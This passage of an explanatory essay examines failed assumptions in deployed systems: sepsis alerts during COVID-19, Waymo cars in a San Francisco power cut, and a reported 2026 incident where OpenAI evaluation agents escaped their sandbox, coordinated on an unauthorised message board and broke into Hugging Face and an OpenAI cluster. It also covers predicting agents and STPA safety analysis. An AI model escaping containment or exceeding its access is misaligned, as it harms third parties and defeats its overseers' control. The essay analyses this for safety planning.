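*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) aligned hospital records by the date of the first COVID-19 case in early 2020. From three weeks before that date to three weeks after it, the total number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of sepsis alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

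Wong and colleagues suggest two reasons why a larger share of patients set off alerts: hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. As a rough calculation, suppose that none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would ever have set off an alert. The remaining patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%. It actually rose to 21%. Cancelled operations could therefore account for part of the higher share, but for none of the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from patients with higher scores.

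Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the program was producing too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. The program may still have been scoring patients correctly, since many of the additional alerts may have been for people who were gravely ill, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong steps for a patient with a virus, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

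Researchers had already worried about alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alerts that they start to ignore them. Wong and colleagues cite works on the subject, including one from 2019. They do not mention any earlier warning that a pandemic could empty the wards of healthier patients and increase the number of alerts at the same time, though someone may have given one.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

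Waymo's driverless cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. The checks rely on a worker being free to answer, which is a safe assumption as long as only a few cars ask at once.

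On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Cars across the affected area reached dark traffic signals and sent requests, creating a backlog.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote workers are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If requests double to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. Smaller power cuts that kept requests below 40 a minute would have given almost no hint of this.

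Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. Other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, which may be a loose description of the same stoppages, since one car can stop several times. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that such a jam may be hard to clear if Waymo's approach treats each car as independent.

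Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand more than 60 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for emergency services. A state law passed in 2024 limits the wait for a human operator to 30 seconds, but only from July 2026.

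Waymo eventually suspended its service. It has since updated the cars to handle dark signals more decisively and says it can bring in more staff during major incidents. Outsiders can't easily judge how many it needs. KQED reports 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars nationwide, while SFCTA says Waymo declined at a city hearing to disclose its ratio of workers to cars.

The city's emergency responders had for years recorded robotaxis getting in their way, and Koopman and Widen had described cars stranding themselves when a concert overloaded the phone network. These earlier warnings did not involve a power cut, but they showed that one event could stop many cars at once or put them in the path of a fire engine. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the December failure looked like one of "operational management" and apparently not of the cars' software.

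### OpenAI's sealed test environment

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving agents exercises in a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the outside world. To see their full ability, it leaves out some of the safeguards its public models have. This is reasonable only if the sandbox contains the agents, and OpenAI's staff, who had tested it, believed it would. They also expected agents working on separate exercises to stay separate. But many of the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, which had its own internet connection.

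In July 2026, agents trying to pass their exercises got past these barriers and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the set, and that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible exercise, whereas a person usually does.

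According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, with the participation of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

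The dates in the company's two accounts show how long the assumption outlived the evidence against it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents on the shared server | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
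| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity made the server unavailable | OpenAI took the server offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | |
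| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part the day after |

OpenAI's decisive alert came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 11 days after they regained access, and 8 days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had gone public three days before the alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

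People inside OpenAI had therefore seen the problem well before the intrusion. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The outside investigators could not check this part because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, and excluded the safeguards and the company's response. The public account of the weeks when someone might have stopped the agents comes mostly from OpenAI.

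Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and required automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in its riskier tests. It already had such monitors but had not run them on the evaluations in question.

### Parts that worked while their surroundings changed

In several of these cases, testing the component alone would have found nothing wrong. MCAS moved the tail in response to a high sensor reading, as its designers intended, but the reading was false. The sepsis program applied the same threshold in April as in January. Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic signals and asked for confirmation when unsure. The mistaken beliefs were about the sensor, the patients or the staff who answered the cars' requests, and would not appear in a specification of the software.

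The Tempe crash and the OpenAI intrusion are different because the systems themselves behaved in ways their makers did not want. Each also needed more than one failure. Uber's software misjudged a pedestrian while the emergency braking was off and the operator was looking at her phone. OpenAI's agents got out of the sandbox while the usual safeguards were missing and the monitors were not running. OpenAI found in later tests that adding the instructions and software from its public product could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It had left those protections out because it assumed the sandbox would make up for their absence.

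Two failures at once are unlikely only if the failures are rare and unrelated, but they sound unlikely anyway, so people tend to take comfort from a second safeguard. Suppose the invented hospital's agent urgently needs an approval in 1% of hours, and clinicians cannot answer quickly in 1% of hours. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.01% of hours, which is less than one hour a year. But a train crash can cause both. If clinicians cannot answer quickly in half of the hours when the agent urgently needs an approval, the two coincide in 0.5% of hours, or about 44 hours a year.

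In the Boeing and Waymo cases, the event that created the need for human help also made that help harder to give. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that made the pilots' task harder. The power cut that made Waymo's cars request help also kept its remote workers too busy to provide it. In Tempe, the operator's distraction was unrelated to the pedestrian, but she had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip, so her supervision added little protection.

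All five systems also relied on people to notice a problem and act, and in each case people responded more slowly or less effectively than the design required. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered, and the Uber operator was not watching. Waymo had too few workers for the number of requests, and a larger staff might well have solved the problem. More staff would probably not have helped at OpenAI on 27 June. Responders there investigated the alert quickly enough and found that the evaluation was responsible, but they misjudged what they had found and let the evaluation continue.

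The delay mattered more when harm built up quickly. Nurses in Michigan took weeks to get the sepsis alerts switched off, but that was less dangerous than a half-minute delay for a pilot. The hospital group believes that a clinician can answer within a few minutes. Someone therefore needs to check whether she can be reached when a train crash fills the emergency department, and whether she would understand from a short request on a screen what the agent was about to do.

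### Knowing how the story ends

Readers of these accounts already know what went wrong, which makes the warnings stand out. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree study, demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). His participants read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of several possible outcomes. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened, and varied that outcome between groups. Participants who were told an outcome rated it as more probable than those who were told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

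Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People don't notice it, which is part of the difficulty. A manager who reads the OpenAI timeline may sincerely believe she would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June.

She might be right, but the outcome alone is not enough evidence. Suppose a company's monitors raise 300 such alerts a year, of which 3 precede a serious breach. Staff who let the work continue will be right 99% of the time. After a breach, investigators study the one alert that mattered and have little reason to look at the 297 that came to nothing, so the breach looks more predictable than it was. Letting the work continue may still be the wrong policy, because a breach does not have to be likely to justify a pause. If a breach costs 1,000 times as much as a pause, the expected cost of continuing after each alert is ten times the cost of pausing.

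The warnings in the five cases also differ in how specific they were. The 2002 study of aircraft certification described a general weakness, and even a close reader would have had no particular reason to suspect a tail control on an aircraft Boeing had yet to design. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the internal network. That is much closer to what happened next, so hindsight is a smaller part of why the outcome now looks obvious.

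OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim also needs some allowance for hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about the incident. The monitors it could have run in July might have done worse.

A dated forecast gives some protection against faulty memory. If the hospital staff write down 95% before the outage, an investigator can correct anyone who later remembers it as 70%, and can see which conditions the staff had in mind.

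### The deployments nobody wrote about

The five cases are also a selective sample, because investigators write reports about crashes and intrusions, and seldom about assumptions that held or whose failure did no harm. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, for example, the crew met the same false reading, cut the power to the tail control after several activations and flew by hand to their destination. The captain told an engineer about the alerts he had seen. The NTSB report covers that flight because the aircraft crashed on its next one.

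Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all the occasions on which the assumption might have failed. Five failures would be a rate of 10% among 50 deployments but 0.01% among 50,000, and the case reports are not enough to distinguish between these rates. Waymo's 7,000 crossings provide part of a count for one evening in one city, but crossings and stoppages are not strictly comparable, because a car might stop for several minutes and then cross safely.

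The sepsis study comes closest to a fair sample. Although it began with complaints at Michigan, it included hospitals in three other health systems and counted alerts whether or not anyone had complained. The share of patients with alerts generally rose in larger hospitals, but the changes in smaller ones varied more, which the headline figures don't show. The study covers only one program during one very unusual disruption, so it is weak evidence of how often hospital software is used on patients it was not set up for.

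The record can also omit failures, because a company may never notice that an assumption has failed, or may notice and keep it private. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible for an intrusion until a week after it had ended, and the victim happened to be a company able to detect the intrusion and willing to announce it. The true number of failures could be well above the number on record, so the record may not overstate how often assumptions fail, even though it leaves out uneventful deployments.

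These five cases were also chosen to illustrate failed assumptions, so it is unsurprising that each contains one. Every system depends on a very large number of beliefs, most of which never come up, so after almost any accident someone can name one that turned out to be false. The cases would be more informative if people had listed their assumptions beforehand and then recorded which failed and which held.

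## Why tested behaviour does not settle untested behaviour

Forecasters need to list their assumptions because tests alone cannot settle what an agent will do. The hospital group has 3,000 clean tests, but they fit at least two explanations of why its agent waits. The agent may treat an approval as permission for a move, or it may treat each request as a chance for clinicians to object, and send the order once they have had enough time to do so. If someone answered within a few minutes in every test, both explanations predict the same 3,000 results. They predict different behaviour only when a request goes unanswered, as it would in the outage.

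In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind work out mathematically what an observer can prove about how an agent will act in a new situation from only its past actions and their results.

### The steps of the argument

The argument assumes that the agent acts as if it consulted a model of what causes what in the world and then chose the action with the best expected result. This assumption is only about behaviour, so the software need not contain anything that looks like a model. It has some theoretical support from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends an earlier proof that one can compute a model of the environment from a sufficiently general agent. The extended proof covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings,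 although random behaviour makes the computed model less accurate.

The argument also assumes that, for every action, the agent's model gives each result the same probability as the training environment does. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding. This assumption favours the observer, because it describes a competent agent that has learned everything its training could teach about the effects of its actions.

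Several models can match the training data equally well. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves a similar result, that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is not enough to identify the model behind it.

Finally, models that make the same predictions in training can favour different actions once someone intervenes to change a condition. For example, a patient's blood pressure in the training data is correlated with the patient's other characteristics. A drug can change the blood pressure without changing the rest, producing combinations that never occurred in training.

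### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody records which kind a patient is. In training, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so the AI prescribes B.

Then the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives two models of what would happen to them.

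| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training | At level 1, Model 1 | At level 1, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | With B only | With B only | With B only |
| 2 | Level 0 | With B only | With neither | With A only |
| 3 | Level 0 | With A only | With B only | With A only |
| 4 | Level 1 | With either | With either | With either |
| 5 | Level 0 | With neither | With B only | With A only |

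Model 1 implies that 20% of patients on the second drug would recover with A and 80% with B. Model 2 implies 80% with A and 40% with B. An AI using Model 1 would keep prescribing B, while one using Model 2 would switch to A. Nothing in the training record shows which model the AI uses, because both produce the same data.

The models disagree only about kinds 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was at level 0 throughout training. Nobody saw how these patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is at level 1, and more training data of the same sort would not show it. In the paper's set-up, Model 1 is true. An AI that had learned Model 2 would have a faultless record but would then choose the treatment that cures 20% of these patients over the one that cures 80%.

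### When an observer can rule an action out

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new condition if an observer can conclusively rule out at least one of its possible actions, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when there are only two possible actions, but the hospital agent has at least three in the outage. If the staff could rule out only that it sends orders and flags them for review, it would be weakly predictable. That would be useful if this were the most dangerous option, but the staff still wouldn't know whether patients would be moved.

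Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact test for weak predictability. For each action *d*, the observer takes three quantities from the training record:

- *p*, how often the new condition held when the agent took that action
- *q*, how often the condition held and the agent also saw the information it will have in the new case
- *y*, the average result in the cases counted by *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1

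Across all the models that fit the record, the expected result of *d* in the new condition lies between a worst case *L* and a best case *H*:

*L*(*d*) = *yq* / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

*H*(*d*) = (*yq* + 1 − *p*) / (*q* + 1 − *p*)

The agent is weakly predictable if and only if *L*(*d*) is greater than *H*(*d\**) for some pair of actions *d* and *d\**. The observer can then rule out *d\**, because its best case is worse than the worst case of *d*.

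The medical AI chooses without information about the individual patient, so *q* equals *p* and the range runs from *yp* to *yp* + 1 − *p*. The range is 1 − *p* wide, which is the share of training in which the condition did not hold. For that share, a model could predict anything from certain recovery to certain failure without contradicting the recorded data.

Blood pressure was at level 1 in 40% of patients. Among these patients, everyone given B recovered, as did half of those given A. The expected result is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for B, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for A. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates among them, the range would be 0.8 to 1 for B and 0.4 to 0.6 for A, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. With these recovery rates, the observer can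 make that prediction whenever more than two-thirds of patients are at level 1.

If a condition held in less than half of training, whichever action the agent took, an observer can never use the theorem to rule anything out. Even if one action always succeeded under the condition and the other always failed, the formula would give them ranges of *p* to 1 and 0 to 1 − *p*, which overlap unless *p* is above one half. In the hospital's tests the crash and the outage never coincided, so *p* is zero and the range for every action runs from 0 to 1.

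But the theorem only shows what is possible. It treats far-fetched models the same as sensible ones, so overlapping ranges don't mean that the actions are equally likely. A forecaster who finds some models more plausible than others can still give a probability, but it will depend on that judgement as well as on the record.

### What happens when the assumptions are weaker

Few agents have a perfect model, and an agent may pursue something slightly different from the result its observers measure. Bellot, Richens and Everitt recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions. The table shows one treatment's worst case minus the other's best case. An observer can rule out a treatment only if a figure in the row is above zero.

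| What the observer assumes | B's worst case minus A's best | A's worst case minus B's best |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model matches training exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI moves to a population with 90% of patients at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
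| Something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Small errors in the agent's model have a limited effect. An unknown goal has a much larger one. If the observer does not know how the AI's idea of health relates to actual recovery, both figures fall to −1, the lowest possible value. For the last row, the paper proves a general result. When an agent learns that some part of its surroundings has changed but not how, no record of its past behaviour, however long, lets an observer rule out any action.

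Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses reliably only between clearly different options. If 70% of patients had been at level 1, B's worst case would be 0.70 and A's best case 0.65. A perfect optimiser would then not choose A, but an agent that ignores differences smaller than 0.1 still might.

Other kinds of knowledge narrow the ranges. If the agent has an accurate model of several settings, the observer can combine the most informative limits from each. Suppose the hospital's agent had also learned to work with the approval link cut. For the range to be narrow, major incidents would then need to be common during those periods, which is easier to satisfy than both events being common in ordinary use. Knowing the causes at work also helps. The medical models can differ so much because unrecorded traits affect both blood pressure and recovery. Recording a variable that accounted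 for this connection would leave fewer possible models.

The paper's framework is also limited because it assumes unlimited data and generally excludes feedback. Excluding feedback means it fits bed assignments less well, since each move changes which beds are free for the next.

### Agents that do not act consistently

All of this assumes that the agent would do the same or nearly the same thing if the situation were repeated, but language models often don't. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and how much is variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In most of their experiments, they gave each model the same question at least 30 times.

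Two agents can each make the wrong move in 20% of runs but differ in how predictable they are. The first fails every time on the same fifth of cases and never on the rest, so all its error is bias. The second has a 20% chance of failing on every case. Measured by squared error, its bias contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so 80% of its error is random. An observer who learned which cases the first agent fails on could predict it perfectly, but the best possible forecast for the second is an 80% chance of a correct move in every case.

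Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The random share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts also had a larger random share than shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the growth.

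The study tested 2025 models and measured the share of their error that was random, so it does not show that newer agents fail often. It is evidence against assuming that an agent is a steady optimiser, particularly on long tasks. Random errors have more chances to build up in an emergency that requires dozens of linked decisions from the hospital agent than in a test with one request and one approval. Averaging several answers reduced the random error in the study, but a hospital cannot do the same with actions such as moving a patient to a ward.

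### Knowing more than behaviour

An observer who also knows how developers trained the agent, or can examine its internal workings, may still fail to predict how it will behave in untested situations. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers even though they knew exactly what was in the training data.

Measurements of a model's internal activity have shown some promise. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the form of the question changed. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The researchers located the part of the model's activity that represents the key step, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then copied that activity from a new question into the model's processing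 of a question it was known to answer correctly. If the output changed as the normal method for the task would imply, they predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly.

The researchers compared this internal method with the usual approach, which relies on the probability the model assigns to its own answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the model's confidence scored 0.79 on familiar price questions and 0.63 after the dollar sign was replaced with a lira sign. The internal method scored 0.91 and 0.86. It was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes they tried.

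The work mainly used one fairly small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks whose mechanism researchers had already at least partly worked out. The method had a smaller advantage where they understood the mechanism poorly. The changes were also superficial, since a price lies between two limits in any currency. An outage changes which action is right, and nobody has mapped how a bed-assignment agent decides to wait. Someone with such a map could do better than the theorem allows, because the theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour.

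### Evidence that behaviour does carry over

The theorem describes the worst case, and actual language models may be more orderly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

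The researchers asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions on each of 500 cases in each subject. Many of the decisions were the same choice in different forms. For instance, a model might have to recommend screening if the chance of disease was at least a third, or decide whether to take a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. Someone who only wants to maximise the expected score should give the same answer to both.

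Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarise each model's view of a case as a single number, which they interpret as its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. For a way of asking or a subject that was not used to fit the method, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models were much harder to predict, especially in new subjects. They also tended to require better odds when the researchers presented a decision as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

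This is good evidence that language models' behaviour is orderly enough to predict, but its application to emergencies is more limited. Even when the subject was new, the researchers estimated a model's belief about a case from other answers it had given about that same case. The hospital could similarly describe the crash and the outage to the agent, ask what it would do, and use the answers to predict its decision. That could be useful and would take few questions, because for the best models a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. But someone would have to think of the situation first. The decisions in the study were also single written answers to a yes-or-no question, whereas the hospital agent acts through other software over several hours.

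Models' probability estimates also shifted as they reasoned. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about a case several times and then gave a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing. An agent's reply in a planning meeting may therefore differ from the conclusion it reaches during an incident.

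Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that more capable models are more predictable, while Hägele and colleagues found that this depended on the task. In one family of models, a smaller share of the larger models' errors was random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The findings are compatible, because a model can become more predictable overall while its remaining mistakes become less so. Suppose a weak model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong, 10 of them at random, and a strong one gets 10 wrong, 6 of them at random. The strong model makes fewer random mistakes, but they are 60% of its mistakes, compared with 25% for the weak one. People who rely on the strong model will see fewer failures but find it harder to predict where the next one will occur.

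### What 3,000 clean tests support

A clean test record is good evidence that the hospital agent seldom moves patients without approval under similar conditions, and the more tests it has passed, the lower its failure rate in those conditions is likely to be. The record is also evidence against any explanation of the agent's behaviour that predicts failures in ordinary use. But it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same clean record.

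Suppose that before the tests the engineer thought the agent was four times as likely to require an approval as to treat silence as consent. If both explanations predict 3,000 clean tests, the odds afterwards are still 4 to 1. They would be 4 to 1 after three million. Say that an agent that requires approval would wait through 99% of such outages, and one that treats silence as consent would wait through 20%. The engineer's forecast should be

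0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.792 + 0.040 = 0.832.

Suppose the group now stages a single run in which nobody answers a request, and the agent waits. That result is about five times more likely (0.99 / 0.20) if the agent requires approval than under the other explanation, so the odds rise to about 20 to 1 and the forecast to 95%. The engineer's original figure would then be justified, provided that the agent behaves the same way in a staged outage as in a real one and that no third explanation fits. The other 3,000 runs could not justify it because every request in them got an answer, and the group can choose the right test only after someone notices this.

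## Listing the assumptions and the situations that would break them

Planners and safety engineers have methods for finding gaps in tests that people might otherwise notice only by luck. They use some methods to identify the assumptions in a plan or a set of commands, and others to imagine failures and produce situations to test. The hospital group needs both kinds, and it makes sense to start with assumptions because many situations can break the same one. For example, a train crash, a fire alarm or a strike could break the assumption that "a clinician can answer within a few minutes", and the group does not have to think of all three to see that it should test how the system handles an unanswered request.

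### Assumptions in the plan

RAND's assumption-based planning starts from a plan that already exists. Dewar (2002), in his later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, divides the work into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Select those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Choose signposts, which are early signs that an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true.
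5. Take hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

The hospital group could list its assumptions by taking each sentence of its plan and asking what must be true for it to hold. "A clinician approves or refuses each move" depends on at least five assumptions: the request reaches a screen, someone with authority over the ward sees it, the patient information in the request is up to date, the answer gets back to the agent, and the agent matches the answer to the right patient. Dewar points out that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Someone who has never seen the plan may therefore be better at this step than the people who wrote it.

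An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change were it false. It is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false while the plan is in force. According to *A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2009), a primary aim of the method is to find assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Some load-bearing assumptions are not critical assumptions in the sense used so far. For example, the staff may correctly predict that the agent will hold a request and wait. If holding the request can harm patients, their plan would still have to change because it relied on waiting being safe.

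Selecting on both properties keeps the list short, but it requires a judgement about which events are plausible, and that judgement can be overconfident. The engineer who told the nurse that the agent always waits would probably have called the approval link invulnerable too. The group can guard against this by deciding which assumptions are load-bearing before anyone discusses how likely they are to fail. It should also record each assumption it then strikes off, who struck it off, and why.

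A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose ward managers need 15 minutes to take over bed moves by telephone, and the backlog becomes dangerous 10 minutes after the link fails. A signpost that appears when the link fails comes five minutes too late. The group would need either an earlier signpost, such as a rising error rate on the network, or a faster way to take over.

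A second approval link over the mobile network would be a shaping action, because it makes an unanswered request less likely. Printed bed lists on every ward would be a hedging action, because they help only if the agent has stopped being useful. The hospital cannot prevent a train crash, so it can only hedge against one. The second link could still fail, because a train crash could overload the mobile network, as the concert did when it stranded the robotaxis.

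### Asking how each command could cause harm

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers in the commands that people and machines give. Companies use it widely in aviation, car-making, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that would cause a loss if the surroundings were bad enough. For the hospital, the loss is harm to a patient. One hazard is that a patient is moved to another ward without clinical approval. Another is that a casualty waits for a bed that the agent could have freed by transferring someone. Analysts then write a rule forbidding each hazard. During the outage, the agent may be unable to obey both rules. The staff tested only the rule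 about approval, so their results did not reveal the conflict.

Next, the analysts draw a map of who controls what, showing each controller (a person, a team or a program), the commands it gives and the information it gets back. They then ask whether each command could cause harm in four cases: if the controller withheld it, gave it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it in force for the wrong length of time. The table applies these questions to two commands in the invented hospital.

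| Could it cause harm if the controller... | The agent orders a transfer | Technicians suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| withheld it? | Casualties wait in corridors although a transfer would free a bed | The agent goes on sending orders that nobody approved |
| gave it? | A patient goes to a ward that cannot treat him | Nobody assigns beds, because ward staff still expect the agent to do it |
| mistimed it? | Porters collect a patient before the new bed is free | The suspension interrupts a chain of moves and leaves one patient without a bed |
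| kept it in force too long or ended it too soon? | Does not apply, because the order is a single message | The agent regains its access before clinicians can answer requests |

The 3,000 tests checked whether the agent gave an order without approval, which covers only part of one cell in this table. They did not measure the harm from orders the agent withheld, and they did not involve the technicians.

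In the last stage, the analysts explain how each unsafe command could come about. Many explanations involve a controller's *process model*, its picture of what it controls. For example, the technicians might fail to suspend the agent because they believe the approval link works, since their screen shows that every request has arrived. Mylius notes that a process model can be wrong because the designers began with a false assumption, or because circumstances changed and nobody updated it. Each explanation therefore adds an assumption to check.

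Analysts can use STPA without assuming that a part has broken, so it suits failures like those of MCAS and the sepsis alerts, where the software did what its designers intended. Investigators have used a related method, CAST, to examine the 737 MAX accidents and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. But they already knew the outcomes, so the results are weak evidence that the same questions would have found the problems beforehand.

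The evidence for using STPA on advanced AI still comes mostly from demonstrations. Mylius applied it to a published sketch of how an AI company might contain an untrusted agent, and found possible causes of failure, including commercial pressure to delay a shutdown. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with help from its developers. He cites Ayvali's 2025 application of STPA to the wider process of developing AI, and earlier work on narrower systems.

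In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to the published account, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that estimate is right, this is a good result for little work. However, the estimate was made after the incidents had happened, and one of the two people who wrote the account also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

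STPA takes work even when analysts care about only one loss, because they need a detailed map of the controllers. A hospital system with 30 commands would produce 120 questions before anyone began explaining the answers. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of this, since the method breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks. He also cites a review by Graydon and Lehman, who think people should treat using language models to write safety arguments as experimental for now. The hospital group could reasonably use assumption-based planning for its whole plan and STPA only for the few commands that could injure someone.

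### Explaining a failure that has not happened

Both methods start from what the group already has, whereas a premortem starts from an imagined failure. In *The premortem*, Collins describes the version that the psychologist Gary Klein published in 2007. The leader explains the plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the full list to strengthen the plan.

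Having people write alone before the discussion gives quieter members a better chance of being heard. In one of Klein's examples, a member of a military project who had said little until then revealed that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The nurse at the hospital could have written down the crash and the outage before the engineer could dismiss them.

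The group also has to choose which failure to announce. If the leader says that the agent moved 11 patients without approval, people will look for reasons it might act too freely. They will probably not consider what happens if it waits four hours while casualties lie in corridors, so the hospital should run the exercise once for each failure.

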